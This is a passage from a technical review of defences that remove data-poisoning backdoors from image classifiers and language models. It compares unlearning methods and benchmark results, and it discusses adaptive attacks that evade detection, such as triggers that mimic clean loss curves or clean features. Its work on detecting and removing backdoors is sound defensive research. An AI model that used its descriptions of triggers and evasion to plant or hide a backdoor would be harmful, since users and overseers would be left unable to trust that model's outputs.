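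2. TICU estimates the trigger from the flagged samples. It looks for words or phrases that are unusually common in them, or for a shared sentence structure.
3. It inserts the estimated trigger into clean texts, so that each text has a triggered twin.
4. Starting from the backdoored model, it minimises L_clean + 1.0 · L_pred + 0.1 · L_rep + 0.05 · L_reg.

L_clean is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on clean texts. L_pred measures the difference between the predictions for the twins, and L_rep measures the difference between their features. L_reg is the squared distance from the backdoored model's parameters, so it keeps the model close to the backdoored one, whereas Robust Gradient Ascent keeps it close to a clean one.

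The prediction term adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, where

KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

and p and q are the class probabilities with and without the trigger. In the film-review example, the sum is 7.6 for a negative review at w = 8 and 5.4 for a positive review at w = −6. It is zero for both at w = 0, so training has a reason to stop there. Chapagain and colleagues also point out that a small divergence limits the change in every probability. If the divergence in one direction is at most 0.02, adding the trigger cannot change any class's probability by more than 0.1. This holds only for the texts and triggers for which the divergence is actually that small.

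The tests covered five models, three datasets and three attacks. The models were BERT, DistilBERT, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2, the last two with about seven billion parameters each. The datasets contained film reviews, social media posts with or without hate speech, and news articles in four categories. One attack inserted rare words, another inserted a fixed phrase, and the third rewrote the text with HiddenKiller. Each attack poisoned 10% of the training samples outside the target class. TICU used the same settings in every test.

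It came closer than the best existing method to the retrained model's triggered accuracy in 30 of the 45 settings. The flip rate was lower in only 17. These four settings show how much the results vary, with the flip rate before each slash and triggered accuracy after it:

| Setting | TICU | Best existing method | Retrained model's triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, reviews, HiddenKiller | 20.0% / 79.4% | 6.0% / 66.9% (negative preference optimisation) | 79.0% |
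| BERT, reviews, fixed phrase | 11.5% / 90.4% | 3.6% / 84.9% (Robust Gradient Ascent) | 89.4% |
| Qwen2, news, HiddenKiller | 28.7% / 75.6% | 18.8% / 78.1% (Robust Gradient Ascent) | 80.9% |
| Mistral, news, HiddenKiller | 69.1% / 46.8% | 68.6% / 45.9% (Robust Gradient Ascent) | 78.5% |

In the Llama 2 setting, TICU had a higher flip rate and much more even accuracy, correctly classifying about 80% of triggered negative reviews and 79% of positive ones. Neither method removed the backdoor from Mistral on rewritten news articles.

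Across all 45 settings, the average gap from the retrained model was 2.5 percentage points for TICU and 3.0 for the best existing method. Half of that difference comes from the Llama 2 setting in the table, where the existing method's results varied widely between runs. The average advantage is therefore small, but the comparison is demanding because TICU is always compared with the best of several existing methods.

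Some of the published figures also need checking. One TICU entry lists a flip rate of 60.3% and a triggered accuracy of 95.3%, which can't both be right when half the samples are outside the target class. A flip rate of 6.03% would fit. For Mistral, the existing methods' flip rates have a standard deviation of exactly zero in all nine settings, even though their accuracy varied between runs.

Chapagain and colleagues also removed parts of the loss one at a time. Without L_reg, the flip rate rose from 9.3% to 40.9% for Qwen2 with news articles and rare words. They conclude that this term helps prevent trigger shifting, but the test doesn't show this, because the flip rate measures predictions that go to the original target class. The paper also doesn't explain why the backdoor became stronger without L_reg, which is surprising because the term holds the model close to its backdoored parameters.

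TICU's main practical limitation is that it must insert the trigger into clean samples. A defender who holds only flagged samples may not know what they have in common. Finding a repeated word is fairly easy, but an image attack that slightly warps the whole picture leaves no patch to copy. Mistakes in flagging could also lead to the wrong trigger. If CUBE flagged a group of genuine reviews that all contain the word "awful", TICU might train the classifier to ignore that word. Chapagain and colleagues acknowledge that detection errors may weaken the method, but did not measure CUBE's accuracy or test TICU with the true trigger.

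### Giving suspected samples a positive target

A defender can instead train the classifier towards a chosen target prediction on the suspected samples, without reconstructing the trigger. If the target probability for class k is qₖ and the predicted probability is pₖ, the cross-entropy loss is −Σ qₖ ln pₖ, and a descent step changes each logit by the learning rate times qₖ − pₖ. This change is zero when the predictions match the target, and the runner-up class has no advantage unless the target favours it. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* attributes the harm from prolonged gradient ascent on CLIP partly to the lack of a reliable direction, which a positive target would supply.

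Using the correct labels as targets, which someone could assign by inspecting each suspected sample, prevents the trigger from shifting predictions only if the relabelled samples with the trigger come from all the classes, including the target class. In the film-review example, the correct label is "negative" for every suspected review, so training on those labels is identical to minimising −ln(1 − p), and w eventually falls below −3 as before.

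A sound classifier gives the review without its trigger a probability of 0.047 for "positive". Using that probability as the target would keep w at exactly zero. Unlike a correct label, a soft target like this specifies how confident the classifier should be.

Uniform targets, which give every class the same probability, don't require knowing the right answer. In the two-class example they would stop w at 3, where the classifier gives both classes equal probability on the suspected reviews and the trigger still pushes predictions towards "positive". Missed poison also easily outweighs uniform targets. In the earlier case of ten classes, the 4,500 missed poisoned images have a combined weight of 0.091, against a weight of 1 for the suspected images. If the classifier cannot tell the triggered images apart, its loss is lowest when it gives the attacker's label a probability of 17.5% and each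 of the others 9.2%. It therefore still predicts the attacker's label, whereas −ln(1 − p) would lower that label's probability to 8.3%.

In 2021, Li and colleagues compared several kinds of relabelling with gradient ascent, in the experiment with a patch attack on CIFAR-10 and a fifth of the data in the suspected set. The attack success rate was 75.1% with uniform labels, 30.2% with the suspected images' labels shuffled, 21.3% with a self-learning method that relies on the trusted set, and 3.0% with gradient ascent. Ascent also had the highest clean accuracy, at 86.1% against 83.5% to 84.4% for the other three, even though at least half of the suspected images were clean. These results are evidence against crude targets, at least for that attack. But the experiment measured only attack success and clean accuracy, so it does not show whether ascent sent the triggered images to another wrong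 class.

More recent results suggest that training on triggered images with correct labels can fail to remove a backdoor, even when the defender has a trigger that works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) searched backdoored networks for alternative patterns that activate the same backdoor, then fine-tuned each network on images with those patterns and their true labels. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 95% for three of the attacks, including one that adds a patch and one that slightly warps the image. For a fourth attack, whose trigger varies with the image, it fell to near chance on CIFAR-10 but remained high on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The paper attributes the failures to a wider set of directions in the features that all activate the backdoor, so suppressing one pattern leaves others that still work. TICU would face the same problem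 if its estimated trigger covered only part of what the model had learned.

Another model's predictions are a more informative target than uniform labels, and using them does not require the defender to inspect the samples. CLIP-Guided Defense uses such predictions as targets, but gives them only a fiftieth of the weight it gives its ascent penalty.

A model retrained without the suspected samples could supply such predictions, if retraining were practical and the remaining data were clean. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), in *CoUn*, observe that a retrained model classifies forgotten samples by their similarity to the data it kept. Their unlearning method imitates this by adjusting the features instead of raising a loss. For a frog with a white patch, similarity to the trusted images should favour "frog", provided the patch no longer dominates the features. The same target would also be correct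 for an ordinary frog photograph that the defender had flagged by mistake.

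## Benchmark tests of backdoor removal

Benchmark papers usually poison a standard dataset with several known attacks, run each defence, and report clean accuracy and attack success rate. Results for defences with an ascent penalty range from near-perfect backdoor removal to no effect, sometimes for the same defence in a single paper. Much of this variation comes from the choice of attacks, which largely determines whether the defence finds the poisoned samples.

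### The 2021 results for Anti-Backdoor Learning

In 2021 Li and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning on CIFAR-10 against ten attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of the training images. They compared it with three defences that use some clean data to repair a finished model. These are the averages over the ten attacks:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.73% | 83.55% |
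| Fine-pruning | 75.07% | 80.62% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 24.38% | 76.56% |
| Neural attention distillation | 20.40% | 80.37% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 7.69% | 84.76% |

Models trained with Anti-Backdoor Learning were slightly more accurate than undefended models, but this could be because the researchers used data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the images) in the middle stage of their method and not for the undefended models. The defended models were 4.4 percentage points less accurate than an undefended network trained on unpoisoned data, which reached 89.12%, although the paper describes the two as nearly equal.

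Success rates after the defence also varied widely between attacks. Four of the ten attacks succeeded less than 0.1% of the time, but the rate was 16.23% for one that blends a faint pattern into the whole picture, 18.46% for one whose trigger varies from image to image, and 29.81% for one that combines features of ordinary objects. Li and colleagues suspected that blended patterns are harder to isolate and unlearn because clean photographs can contain similar ones. Average attack success on two other datasets was close to that on CIFAR-10, at 7.27% for German road signs and 6.00% for a 12-class subset of ImageNet.

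They also varied the amount of poison while keeping the suspected set at 1% of the data. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, attack success ranged from 0% to 13.36% across six attacks. With half of the images poisoned, it was 4.98% for a patch and between 16% and 28% for three other triggers. At 70%, the patch attack succeeded 5.02% of the time, but the blended and varying triggers succeeded more than 60% of the time. Under the published formula, the 500 suspected images would still outweigh the poisoned images missing from the suspected set, by 1 to 0.70, so the weights alone don't explain why those two attacks still worked.

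### Penalising compared with deleting and retraining

The 2021 results that favoured gradient ascent over deletion came from a patch attack on 10% of CIFAR-10, with 20% of the data in the suspected set. Li and colleagues also describe a comparison with 1%. Each cell gives attack success rate, then clean accuracy:

| Method | 1% suspected | 20% suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, then continue training | 100% / 85.02% | 99.12% / 83.64% |
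| Delete, then retrain from scratch | 100% / 85.24% | 11.21% / 86.02% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 3.04% / 86.11% | 3.04% / 86.11% |

Retraining could not have worked with only 1% of the images flagged, because at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images stayed in the data. The penalty succeeded with the same flagged images, which is good evidence that it can work with only a few correctly identified poisoned samples. A defender who planned to delete samples would flag many more, so the 20% column is the fairer test of deletion.

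The bottom row is identical in both columns and matches the result in the paper's main table, for which the isolation rate was 1%. Li and colleagues probably reused that result, because a suspected set twenty times as large, at least half of it clean, would almost certainly have changed the scores. If so, the comparison of 3.04% with 11.21% is between penalising 500 images and deleting 10,000. It is still informative, since each method gets a set size that suits it, but it does not show that the penalty works when half the suspected set is clean.

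With better detection, deleting suspected images and retraining can outperform Anti-Backdoor Learning. Zhao and Wressnegger repeated the patch attack in 2025 with the same poisoning rate and type of network. Their delete-and-retrain method, HARVEY, flagged all 5,000 poisoned images and about 1,000 clean ones. Its attack success rate was 1.50% and its clean accuracy was 89.52%, compared with 4.46% and 82.72% for Anti-Backdoor Learning.

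They found the same ranking over a wider set of attacks, again mostly at 10% poisoning:

| Dataset and network | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 99.49% / 89.64% | 5.54% / 82.82% | 1.19% / 88.91% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.99% / 93.73% | 11.23% / 88.49% | 0.85% / 93.56% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 99.86% / 57.02% | 16.95% / 47.17% | 0.11% / 57.08% |

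On average attack success, Anti-Backdoor Learning did about as well in these benchmark tests as in its original tests. Its loss of clean accuracy, between five and ten points, was a bigger problem. The average attack success on Tiny ImageNet comes almost entirely from one attack, a blended trigger that succeeded 99.99% of the time. The other five attacks each succeeded less than 2% of the time. The ResNet-18 averages don't quite match the six attacks listed and seem to include a seventh.

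Other work on unlearning poisoned data has reached mixed conclusions. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues reached a negative one in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites their work on the difficulties when the defender doesn't know all of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster reported progress on that problem in *Potion* (2024). Their method, a refinement of selective synaptic dampening, has no ascent penalty and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

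### Attacks that defeat the selection step

A much harder set of attacks appears in the 2025 tests by Xu and colleagues. They ran eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 variant and a poisoning rate of 5%. For attacks that leave labels unchanged they give a rate of 50%, which must mean half of the target class, or 2,500 images. That is also 5% of the dataset. The table shows attack success rates after each defence:

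| Attack | Type | Anti-Backdoor Learning | D-BR | CLIP-Guided Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Blend | Fixed blended picture | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SSBA | Trigger varies by image | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 81.2% | 60.2% | 0.3% |
| BPP | Reduced colour depth | 99.8% | 85.5% | 0.3% |
| IAB | Trigger varies by image | 83.0% | 84.8% | 0.7% |
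| CTRL | Labels unchanged | 2.4% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| SIG | Labels unchanged | 0.4% | 49.6% | 0.0% |
| LC | Labels unchanged | 5.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| FLIP | Images unchanged | 99.6% | 22.1% | 0.5% |
| GCB | Images unchanged | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | | 43.7% | 46.1% | 0.2% |

Average clean accuracy was 91.7% for the undefended models, 87.5% for Anti-Backdoor Learning, 87.2% for D-BR and 93.2% for CLIP-Guided Defense. Against Anti-Backdoor Learning, six attacks succeeded at most 5.2% of the time and the other five at least 81%, so the average attack success rate of 43.7% describes its performance poorly.

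Unlike SSBA, WaNet, BPP and IAB were designed for attackers who control the training process. Xu and colleagues note that such attacks can work through poisoned data alone if the attacker adds "noise samples", which carry a different version of the trigger and keep their correct labels. Because these samples stop the network from treating any warping as a sign of the target class, it has to learn the exact pattern, which probably takes longer. If the network learns the trigger slowly, Anti-Backdoor Learning's suspected set would consist largely of easy clean images.

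This explanation fits the results, but the paper doesn't report how many of the suspected images were poisoned. Results also depend on the setup. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests with twice as much poison, Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced IAB's success rate to 6.32% on ResNet-18. WaNet still succeeded 55.81% of the time on that network, but only 4.14% on the smaller WideResNet. They also reported the best of six thresholds, which would have improved the defence's results.

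D-BR had trouble with poisoned images whose labels were unchanged, but Anti-Backdoor Learning did not. If an image with a trigger already belongs to the target class, its features change less in D-BR's rotation test, because the object and the trigger indicate the same class. Loss is a clearer signal in these cases because the trigger makes an already correct label even easier to learn.

FLIP and GCB change only the labels. The poisoned samples therefore look like ordinary mislabelled photographs, which are hard for a network to learn, so their loss is high. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags the samples with the lowest loss, so it would flag the wrong ones. CLIP-Guided Defense can still detect the poisoned samples because their labels don't match the pictures.

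With CLIP-Guided Defense, average attack success was also between 0.1% and 1.0% on three more datasets, though some of the attacks were weak to begin with. The paper says it included only attacks with at least 90% success, but the undefended average for unchanged-label attacks on CIFAR-100 was 38.3%. In a further test of three attacks on each of 17 datasets, attack success was below 10% in 49 of the 51 cases.

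### Several attacks at once

A dataset scraped from the web could contain poison from several attackers. Alex and colleagues simulated this in 2025 by poisoning about 8% of the images in CIFAR-10 using seven attacks at once. They used six attacks on road-sign images and five on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

BaDLoss records the loss of every training sample over many epochs and compares each sample's loss curve with those of 250 verified clean samples. It deletes the 40% of samples with the most unusual curves and retrains. In its developers' tests on CIFAR-10, this lowered average attack success from 81.12% to 7.98%, and clean accuracy from 91.76% to 88.43%. With the defence, attack success was 10.29% on road signs and 19.17% on Imagenette.

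The paper lists an average of 63.87% for Anti-Backdoor Learning on CIFAR-10, but this is not a test of the penalty. According to an appendix, gradient ascent proved unstable, so the researchers deleted the 15% of samples with the lowest loss and retrained instead. The instability is also relevant, though they give no figures for it.

This modified version failed even when they ran the attacks one at a time, averaging 81.34%, slightly worse than no defence. Against a single patch attack on 500 images, deleting 7,500 suspects still left attack success at 92.36%, so many of the patched images must have remained in the training set. In 2021, Li and colleagues reported attack success of 3.01% with the same share of patched images, but they used a smaller network and included the penalty. Low loss evidently does not reliably indicate poison across training setups. Alex and colleagues found that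 networks learned some triggers more slowly than clean images, and others more slowly at first and then faster.

When the training data contains several attacks, samples with a trigger that the network learns very quickly may fill a suspected set of fixed size, leaving the other attacks undetected.

Only one defence in this comparison, which corresponds to D-BR, kept gradient ascent. Average attack success against it was 75.42% with all seven attacks present on CIFAR-10 and 81.99% with single attacks, so the number of attacks can't be the main reason it failed. Alex and colleagues found that the defence's measure of feature movement was very sensitive to the details of training, which again suggests a problem with selection.

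### Language models

In *DUP* (presented at the AAAI conference in 2026), Hu, Ding and colleagues consider a defender who has downloaded a language model that may contain a backdoor. The defender has a small set of clean texts but no access to the training data.

A detector first flags incoming texts whose internal features lie far from those of clean texts or change unusually from layer to layer. The defender then trains a small set of added weights with a two-part loss. One part is ordinary cross-entropy on clean texts. The other part rewards a larger Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new predictions on flagged texts from the backdoored model's predictions.

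This penalty resembles gradient ascent but is bounded, because the backdoored model's predictions stay fixed. If that model gives the less likely of two classes a probability of 0.001, the divergence cannot exceed −ln 0.001, or about 6.9.

The researchers tested DUP on film reviews with 20% of the training data poisoned. They used BERT, BART and two language models with about three billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, a biblical style and an unusual sentence structure. Across the 16 settings, attack success ranged from 0% to 5.81% with DUP and was never below 17.76% with any of three competing defences. Clean accuracy with DUP ranged from 83.53% to 91.98%. The table doesn't include undefended models, but in three Llama settings a competing defence kept accuracy at about 93%, while DUP kept it between 90% and 91%.

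The detector made many errors in some of these cases. With BERT and the sentence-structure trigger, it missed 44% of the poisoned texts, yet attack success fell to 5.48%. This supports the 2021 finding that a penalty can work with an incomplete suspected set. But the paper doesn't report accuracy on triggered reviews from both classes, so the scores can't rule out trigger shifting.

A defender may also benefit from removing a backdoor other than the attacker's. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with one to eight billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. Some triggers switched the output to French or German, and others changed its sentiment or capitalisation. Two made the model state a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

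Training on texts in which a backdoor's trigger was followed by the ordinary continuation removed one backdoor at a time. This method gives the model a desired output to learn and involves no gradient ascent. Only 1% of the training texts contained the trigger, and 20 training steps were enough.

In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not suppress it. The fixed-sentence backdoors stayed almost fully active when the researchers removed other kinds. In general, a backdoor disappeared when removing another one changed the model's internal activations in nearly the same way as removing it directly would have.

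Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of suppressing unknown ones too. If removing one backdoor generally suppresses others, it would also help a defender whose suspected set contains only one of several attacks. But every trigger in the study was a sequence of three unusual words, so the models may simply have learned to ignore such sequences, as the researchers acknowledge. Removing one backdoor might have no effect on another that is triggered by a sentence structure or a writing style.

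### Selection, tuning and unknown attacks

The attack success rate can stay high because a defence suspected the wrong samples or because it penalised the right ones ineffectively. The rate alone can't separate these causes, but two experiments come closer to doing so.

In 2021 Li and colleagues applied their penalty to images with reconstructed triggers. They used 500 clean images and a method called Neural Cleanse to search the backdoored network for a pattern that activates the backdoor, then trained the network against that pattern. Attack success fell to 1.17% for the blended trigger, compared with 16.23% when the penalty used isolated training images, and was 0.12% for the patch. Clean accuracy for the blended trigger was about a point lower than with isolated images. The lower attack success suggests that the selected images accounted for much of the weakness against blending, although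 the two procedures also differed in other ways.

Xu and colleagues provide evidence in the other direction. They kept their CLIP-based selection and removed parts of the loss, with these average results over four types of attack:

| Parts of the loss | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 93.8% | 88.1% |
| Trusted loss only | 86.3% | 92.9% |
| Trusted loss and penalty | 53.5% | 93.0% |
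| Trusted loss and distillation from CLIP | 13.5% | 92.9% |
| All three | 0.1% | 93.1% |

The two-part objective left more than half of the attack success, even when the suspected samples were good enough for the full method to remove nearly all of it. This could be because gradient ascent starts slowly. If the classifier gives a false label a probability of 0.999 and CLIP gives it almost none, distillation initially pushes that label's logit down about 20 times as hard as the penalty does, even though distillation has a much smaller weight. The penalty pushes harder than distillation once the probability drops below about 0.98. However, Xu and colleagues chose the penalty weight for the full loss, and a larger weight might have made the two-part objective more effective.

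Alex and colleagues propose a more direct test that would compare removal methods on identical sets of flagged samples. The main comparisons here don't do this, because each defence flags samples in its own way.

Tuning also makes the results uncertain. New methods nearly always rank first in the papers that introduce them, where researchers know their own method best and choose its settings while looking at attacks like those in the final test. Some of these papers limit the problem. Alex and colleagues tuned the defences on CIFAR-10 and used the same settings on road signs and Imagenette, while Zhao and Wressnegger chose the best threshold, which favoured their competitor. Even so, small differences between scores mean little. With the same settings, one table gives BaDLoss an average attack success rate of 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and another gives 11.35%, mainly because the figure for one blended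 trigger is 6.16% in the first and 29.69% in the second.

Most of the attacks were also public before the defences existed, but a few tests allow for an attacker who knows the defence. Xu and colleagues randomly hid half of a striped trigger, made it fainter, or did both, and CLIP-Guided Defense still held attack success to 2.4% or less. Hu and colleagues trained backdoored models to give poisoned texts features similar to those of clean ones. Against DUP, this raised the success of the biblical-style trigger on BERT from 5.81% to 12.28%. Alex and colleagues describe an attack on BaDLoss that would give poisoned images the same loss curves as clean ones, but they did not run it because designing the trigger would require repeated training runs.

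## Controlled experiments with errors in the suspected set

A benchmark score depends on both the choice of suspected samples and the effect of the penalty. In 2024, Li separated the two by building suspected sets for Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning by hand, each with a known number of mistakes.

### Suspected sets built by hand

Li poisoned 10% of the training images, which is 5,000 in CIFAR-10 and 10,000 in Tiny ImageNet. Five of the six suspected sets contained only poisoned images, but four of these missed some of the poison. The sixth contained all the poisoned images and an equal number of clean ones. The table covers a white patch and ISSBA, an attack that hides a different faint pattern in every image. Each cell gives attack success rate, then clean accuracy:

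| Suspected set | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, ISSBA | Tiny ImageNet, patch | Tiny ImageNet, ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the poison | 10.09% / 98.18% | 100% / 98.31% | 0.32% / 61.95% | 57.84% / 64.94% |
| 20% of the poison | 9.89% / 97.58% | 100% / 98.18% | 0.01% / 57.89% | 0.15% / 58.70% |
| 50% of the poison | 6.41% / 96.30% | 0% / 96.94% | 0% / 54.03% | 0% / 22.50% |
| 90% of the poison | 0.88% / 97.94% | 0% / 97.99% | 0% / 63.43% | 0% / 38.63% |
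| All the poison | 0.88% / 98.28% | 0% / 98.23% | 0% / 65.95% | 0.16% / 46.97% |
| All the poison and as many clean images | 0.67% / 97.83% | 0% / 98.16% | 0% / 37.18% | 0.05% / 16.37% |

Li may have included triggered images that really belong to the target class when calculating attack success rates. An accurate classifier unaffected by the trigger would then score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. I-BAU, a competing defence in the paper, did score between 9% and 10.3% against five of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, and just under 0.5% against two on Tiny ImageNet. If Li scored the hand-built sets in the same way, flagging a tenth of the poison was already enough to make the CIFAR-10 model ignore the white patch. The rates near zero would then suggest trigger shifting, since the model would almost never predict the target class for triggered images, even those that belong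 to it. Whether or not Li counted the target-class images, the fall from 100% to 0% for ISSBA would mean that the original backdoor was gone.

### When poisoned samples stay in the trusted set

On CIFAR-10, ISSBA still succeeded every time when Li flagged a tenth or a fifth of the poisoned images, and never when Li flagged half. A third attack, which adds a faint, smooth pattern to the image, succeeded 95.32%, 82.28% and 0.06% of the time at the same three fractions. The ratio of missed to flagged images probably explains much of this. With a tenth of the poison flagged, nine missed images reinforce the backdoor for every one that counteracts it, whereas with half flagged the numbers are equal. Anti-Backdoor Learning removed a patch backdoor with only a tenth of the poison flagged, but its formula gives a small suspected set as much total weight as the trusted set.

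Poisoned images that go unflagged can also reduce clean accuracy. With half of the ISSBA images flagged on Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy was 22.50%, even though the suspected set contained no clean images. It was 64.94% with a tenth flagged and 46.97% with all of them flagged. The flagged and missed images share a trigger and a label, so the network keeps learning the association from the missed images and unlearning it from the flagged ones.

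The conflict was most extreme when Li let the network both learn and unlearn every flagged image. Each ascent step raises the loss on an image, so the next ordinary step on it is larger and leaves the next ascent step more to undo. The updates never shrink away, and they keep disturbing parameters that clean images depend on. With the smooth pattern, clean accuracy fell from 97.77% to 64.06% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.03% to 26.49% on Tiny ImageNet. The attacks still almost never succeeded, so a defender who measured only attack success would have missed the problem.

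Relabelling depends even more on finding most of the poison. In 2021 Li and colleagues repeated their relabelling tests with only 500 of the 5,000 patched images flagged. Shuffled labels, random labels and labels from a second model all left attack success above 99.9%, whereas the penalty worked with the same number flagged. A relabelled image has no more weight than any other, so the 4,500 missed images outweigh the 500 corrected ones. The second model was trained on the remaining data, so it would also have learned the backdoor and given many images the attacker's label again.

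Even a few missed poisoned samples may matter when training includes no penalty. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, attach a second, shallow classifier to the early layers of a network, where it learns triggers quickly. The main classifier trains on the 80% of samples whose loss in the shallow classifier falls least, and on a few suspected samples with corrected labels. They report that fewer than five poisoned samples in the trusted set noticeably raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10.

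That is a surprisingly small number, given that Li and colleagues had described attacks that succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned images as powerful. Jiang and colleagues don't say how large the increase was, but their detection results give the claim some support. For the five attacks where the method had caught all 5,000 poisoned images by the tenth epoch, final attack success was below 2%. For the other four attacks, it had missed roughly 10, 20, 280 and 420 images, and final attack success was 3.21%, 8.95%, 12.15% and 25.64%. Attack success rises with the number of missed images, but these are four different attacks, and a trigger that is harder to detect may also be harder to remove.

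Some poisoned samples contribute much more to an attack than others, so the number missed is not enough to predict whether the attack will still work. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one wrong prediction and estimates which training images contributed to it. One attack it was tested on, Witches' Brew, makes faint changes to training images, but not their labels, so that the model misclassifies a chosen test image. The method found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack completely, while retraining without the other 403 poisoned images left it fully effective.

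The comparison isn't quite fair because the first group also included about 2,800 wrongly flagged clean images, and deleting those might have changed the prediction too. Even so, the contrast with the paper's other attacks is large. A patch backdoor disappeared even when the defender missed some of the poison, but a trigger spread across the whole image survived unless the defender found nearly all of it.

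More recent evidence also suggests that many missed samples are weak ones. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) presents Telltale, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in how each sample's loss fluctuates late in training. Telltale missed 67 poisoned images from a warping attack and 14 from ISSBA. The backdoored model assigned 40 of the 67 and 9 of the 14 to classes other than the target, so it had apparently never learned the attacker's label for most of the missed images.

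### When clean samples are suspected

In Li's hand-built test, adding clean images to the suspected set did almost no harm on CIFAR-10 but did a great deal on Tiny ImageNet. For the white patch, clean accuracy fell by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and by almost 29 points on Tiny ImageNet, from 65.95% to 37.18%. Li flagged one in nine of the clean images on both datasets, so the share alone can't explain the difference.

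One possible reason is that Tiny ImageNet has fewer similar images to support a correct label, with only about 450 clean images per class after the poisoning, compared with about 4,500 in CIFAR-10. The models were also less certain on Tiny ImageNet, misclassifying about a third of the test images. Plain ascent pushes harder on less certain predictions, and with 200 classes, a small drop in the correct class's score is more likely to make another class the top prediction.

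Li's formula for the size of the ascent steps may have added to this, because it includes the number of classes. Their size starts at nearly six times the ordinary learning rate and shrinks as the loss on suspected images rises. At a loss of 5, it is 2.6 times the ordinary rate with ten classes, but 5.8 times with the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Suspected images made up a fifth of the data in this test, so equal batch sizes would give one ascent step for every five ordinary ones. The two kinds of step could then have moved the parameters by similar total amounts on Tiny ImageNet. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

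Li's other results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the composition of the suspected set matters more than the number of clean images in it. The next table compares the hand-built set with three sets that the flagging network chose, all for the white patch. The counts are calculated from the error rates Li reports.

| Suspected set | Clean images in it | Clean share | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 10% poisoning | about 2,500 | 35% | 98.19% |
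| Hand-built, 10% poisoning | 5,000 | 50% | 97.83% |
| Network, 5% poisoning | about 2,700 | 58% | 94.05% |
| Network, 2% poisoning | about 4,500 | 86% | 88.27% |

The hand-built set contained the most clean images but lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. The order is the same for ISSBA, where clean shares of 34%, 50%, 58% and 80% gave clean accuracies of 98.35%, 98.16%, 96.78% and 91.78% respectively. The step-size formula could again be responsible, because poisoned images soon reach a very high loss under ascent, which raises the batch's average loss and shrinks the next step. This partly protects the clean images flagged with them. The network's mistakes may also have been more damaging than Li's own selection because they were concentrated in a few kinds of easy image.

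A more capable flagging network makes more of these mistakes. When Li gave it two or three layers instead of one, it became confident about many clean images, and the main network then unlearned them. For the white patch on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy dropped from 98.19% with one layer to 56.09% with two and 18.04% with three.

On Tiny ImageNet the same change caused a drop of only about seven points, from 66.35% to 59.11%. This reverses the pattern in the hand-built test, probably because most Tiny ImageNet images were still difficult for the deeper flagging networks, which therefore flagged far fewer of them. A detector that rarely produces false positives can thus do little harm even on a dataset that is very sensitive to them.

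A stricter threshold restored most of the lost clean accuracy. When Li required a confidence of 0.998 instead of 0.95 from the three-layer network, clean accuracy rose from 18.04% to 92.79%. With two layers and a threshold of 0.99, it recovered to 97.65%. Li chose these values after examining how confident the flagging network was on the poisoned training data, so a defender can't infer from them which threshold would suit a new dataset. With the standard one-layer network, a low threshold did less harm. Lowering it to 0.90 put 12% to 15% of the clean CIFAR-10 images in the suspected set, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 3.8 points.

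For methods with a fixed isolation rate, the rate controls both kinds of error. Li and colleagues varied it from 1% to 20% in their 2021 tests of Anti-Backdoor Learning, using six attacks that each poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. Higher rates lowered both attack success and clean accuracy, and they concluded that rates below 5% worked reasonably well against all six attacks. At rates below 10%, the suspected set could have contained only poisoned images, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from applying gradient ascent to more images rather than from wrongly including clean ones.

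*Δ-Influence* comes closer to isolating the effect of false positives because it applies several removal methods to the same flagged images, which is roughly the comparison that Alex and colleagues recommend. For the trigger spread across the whole image, the detector found all 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 but also flagged about 3,300 clean ones. SCRUB, an unlearning method that includes gradient ascent, and selective synaptic dampening both removed the poison but substantially reduced accuracy. Retraining without the flagged images removed the poison with hardly any loss of accuracy.

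Deleting 3,300 good images from a dataset of 50,000 only loses information, whereas ascent on those images trains the model against correct labels. In the same tests, continuing to train on the unflagged images worked about as well as retraining. This conflicts with the 2021 result in which continued training left a patch attack at 99.12%, possibly because the learning rate or training length differed.

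### When the whole dataset is clean

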